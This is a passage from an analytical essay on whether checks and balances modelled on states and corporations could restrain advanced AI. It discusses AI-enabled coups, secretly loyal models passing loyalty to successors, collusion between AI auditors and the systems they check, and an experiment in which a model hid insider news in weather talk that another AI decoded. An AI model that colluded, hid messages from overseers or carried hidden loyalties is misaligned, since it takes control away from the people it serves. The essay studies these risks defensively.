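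An obvious objection is that Rost defines his system as beyond human understanding and then faults it for failing tests that require understanding. He replies that the same tests give varied results for real institutions, with central banks largely passing on accountability and COMPAS partly failing on legitimacy. This shows that the tests are not impossibly strict, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because the superintelligent system's bad result still follows largely from its definition. His explanation of why the checks would fail together is more valuable than his conclusion that the system fails the tests.

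### One system or many

Rost assumes that the system is at least trying to do its job, which strengthens his conclusion, since oversight fails even in this favourable case. His assumption that there is only one such system weakens the conclusion, and he acknowledges that several systems checking one another might do better.

The best reply for supporters of the comparison is that if the checkers are AI systems too, they may be comparable in intelligence to the system they check. A rival AI system could read the rate-setter's reasoning and direct the legislature to one false figure, much as the car park owner's engineer directed the judge to page 212. Rost thinks any workable design would probably need mutual checks of this kind.

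The legislature still needs the rival to be on its side. Evans and colleagues write that an agent's identity matters less than its ability to fill a role, but a judge who secretly works for the defendant can fill the role convincingly. Courts guard against this by choosing judges with long public records and letting other judges hear appeals. A government could examine its AI auditors in similar ways, but it would face the same problems of testing and collusion that made the auditors necessary.

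Rivals also have to stay roughly equal. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) considers a group of AI systems that band together against any member that breaks the rules, and concludes that this works only while no member is stronger than the rest combined. If one of ten equal systems doubled its strength every month while the others stayed the same, after four months it would be 16 times as strong as each of the others and stronger than all nine combined. States face the same danger from a rising power, but armies usually take years to build, and neighbouring states can watch them grow.

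### Speed, copies and common origins

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, told Zershaaneh Qureshi in an interview that checks and balances had evolved over centuries "to work at human speeds and human capability levels" and might not carry over to AI. Hadshar, Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden estimate in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that an advanced system could do a month's or even a year's worth of human thinking in a day.

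European law gives national parliaments eight weeks to object that a proposed EU law oversteps the Union's role. At those speeds, an opposing system would do between four and a half and 56 years of thinking before the deadline. The delay would still have some value, because thinking alone does not move money or build anything, and software can make even a very fast system wait. But the system would have prepared for every reply the parliaments could make.

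Institutions grow by recruiting people. A bank that wants to double its staff has to hire people with consciences, friends outside the bank and perhaps experience of how an honest bank works. An AI developer with enough computers can double its workforce by copying a model, but the copies would bring no outside view. Forethought thinks developers could afford to run millions or billions of copies by 2030.

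People also understand one another partly because they are alike. A voter who has never met a minister can still guess what might tempt or frighten one. An AI agent and its AI auditor may have the same developer and similar training, so their likeness could help them predict each other more than it helps people predict either. Evans and colleagues can fairly reply that language models learn about people from an enormous record of human social life, which makes them less alien than a mind built from scratch. But this knowledge is weaker evidence about the models' goals, since a fraudster also has to know what honest people expect.

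### Staff who can refuse

Even a dictator needs soldiers to shoot, clerks to process orders and engineers to keep the power running. Forethought describes people's reluctance to obey illegal or unethical orders as a crucial check on power throughout history. This check is informal, but many of the formal ones depend on it. A court's ruling against a president matters because officials and police officers will act on it.

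Suppose a general needs 500 soldiers to seize a parliament, and each has a 1% chance of warning somebody beforehand. If they decide independently, the chance that all 500 keep quiet is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. Five hundred robots running copies of one model would probably all make the same decision, and if the general controlled their instructions, they would probably decide as he wanted. He might not need many more, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

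Such robots could enable a coup even if nobody built them for that purpose. Forethought imagines an army that hurriedly replaces soldiers with robots during a crisis and trains the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first if they conflict. The head of state then gives an illegal order. An AI company's chief executive might also have obedient AI staff make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Those models could pass the loyalty on to later ones, and eventually to the systems that the army buys.

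Even a perfectly obedient AI system could pose these dangers. This exposes a serious weakness in the comparison with states, which are powerful but consist of people who can refuse to go along. *The state as a model for AI control and alignment* itself warns that computing could destabilise the international order by reducing the number of people involved in a state's decisions. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect a similar loss of human influence even without a coup. They argue that as AI replaces human labour, it can weaken voting and consumer choice, along with the less formal influence people have because institutions need them.

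Forethought proposes remedies for each of the main dangers.

| Danger | Proposed remedies | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| AI staff obey one leader | Train systems to follow the law; divide command of military AI among several officials; buy it from several suppliers | The law may be unclear in a constitutional crisis |
| Models have secret loyalties | Let independent auditors inspect models, training data and code; give different teams control of different stages; check models for later tampering | The developer may have far better AI than its auditors |
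| A few people control the strongest AI | Disclose what systems can do; share access with auditors, employees and legislators from all major parties | Wider access can help terrorists or hostile states |

It also recommends hard-coded off switches for autonomous weapons, and perhaps a ban on using them against a country's own citizens. Forethought admits that a determined leader could remove many of these protections. But some, such as a supplier's terms of service, can't be changed without another party's consent. Some would-be plotters also act only when they see an easy opportunity, so protections that prevent such opportunities could stop them, even if they would not stop someone as determined as Caesar.

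AI could refuse terrible orders more reliably than humans do. Soldiers sometimes obey such orders out of fear, while a well-trained model might refuse every time, in every copy. To do so, the model would sometimes have to refuse an order that a commander insisted was legal. A system willing to overrule its commander is also harder for people to control, which is a problem if its judgement is wrong or its aims are bad. A reasonable compromise is to let a system decline to act but never resist being switched off.

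### Punishment and shame

Courts restrain organisations largely by threatening the people inside them. They can imprison a corporation's directors, though not the corporation itself, and its shareholders can lose their money. An AI system that runs with hardly any staff leaves courts few people to threaten besides its owner.

Much of the restraint on people comes before any court is involved. Foresight Institute points out that contracts never cover everything, so people rely on customs to fill the gaps and refuse to deal with anyone who breaks those customs. Someone tempted to cheat can imagine how others would react and feel ashamed in advance. People are also fairly bad at faking their motives. The institute concedes that designers will find it difficult to build agents that feel this kind of shame, and calls an agent with an unlimited ability to fake its motives "frightening".

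In a small example, De Witt and colleagues gave an AI system bad inside news about Microsoft and told it not to reveal the news, though it could discuss the weather. When someone asked about investing in the company, the system wrote about clouds on the horizon. Human readers saw nothing unusual, but another AI system decoded the warning.

Training may give models something that restrains them as shame restrains people. A model that reliably declined to lie, even when it would never be caught, would be safer than many people. But that safety would come from motivation control, so anyone who uses it to defend the comparison with states and corporations has given up the claim that institutions can constrain powerful agents without relying on their good motives.

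### When people have nothing to trade

States put up with their citizens' demands partly because they need taxes, workers and soldiers. Forethought compares a highly automated country to one with a "resource curse", where a government funded by natural resources often becomes less accountable to its citizens. A government that could fund itself by taxing a few AI companies might similarly have less reason to care whether most people prospered. The resource curse is some of the most relevant evidence from states, and it counts against relying on their good behaviour once they no longer need people.

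Foresight Institute's best answer is comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose an AI system can design 100 circuits or write 1,000 letters in an hour, while a person can design one circuit or write 100 letters. In the time the system would take to write 100 letters, it could design ten circuits. If it gives the person five circuits to write the letters instead, it ends up with five more circuits than if it had written them itself, and the person gets five circuits for an hour that would otherwise have produced one.

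The calculation assumes that the system has to trade. If the land and energy that support the person for an hour could instead run computers that design 20 circuits, the system would gain more by taking those resources than by buying the letters. Even if it respected property, it would never pay more for the letters than it would cost to produce them itself, and that might be less than a person needs to live on. Comparative advantage explains why trade can benefit both sides, but it doesn't guarantee a living wage, and somebody still has to prevent theft.

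*Precedents for the Unprecedented* argues from historical analogies that a much smarter and better organised newcomer usually rebuilds its surroundings to suit itself, in ways the earlier inhabitants cannot undo. The cases were chosen to show this, so they cannot establish how often it happens, but they show what can happen when no third party is strong enough to protect the weaker side. A customer who sues a bank, by contrast, has a state to enforce the judgment.

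Foresight Institute hopes that many AI systems, none of them dominant, would provide this protection out of self-interest. Each would want rules that secure its property against the others, and the same rules could protect people. The institute suggests that people strengthen their own position now, while they can still influence how those rules develop. That seems sensible, but the systems could exclude people from the rules, just as human societies have often protected their members' property while taking land from outsiders.
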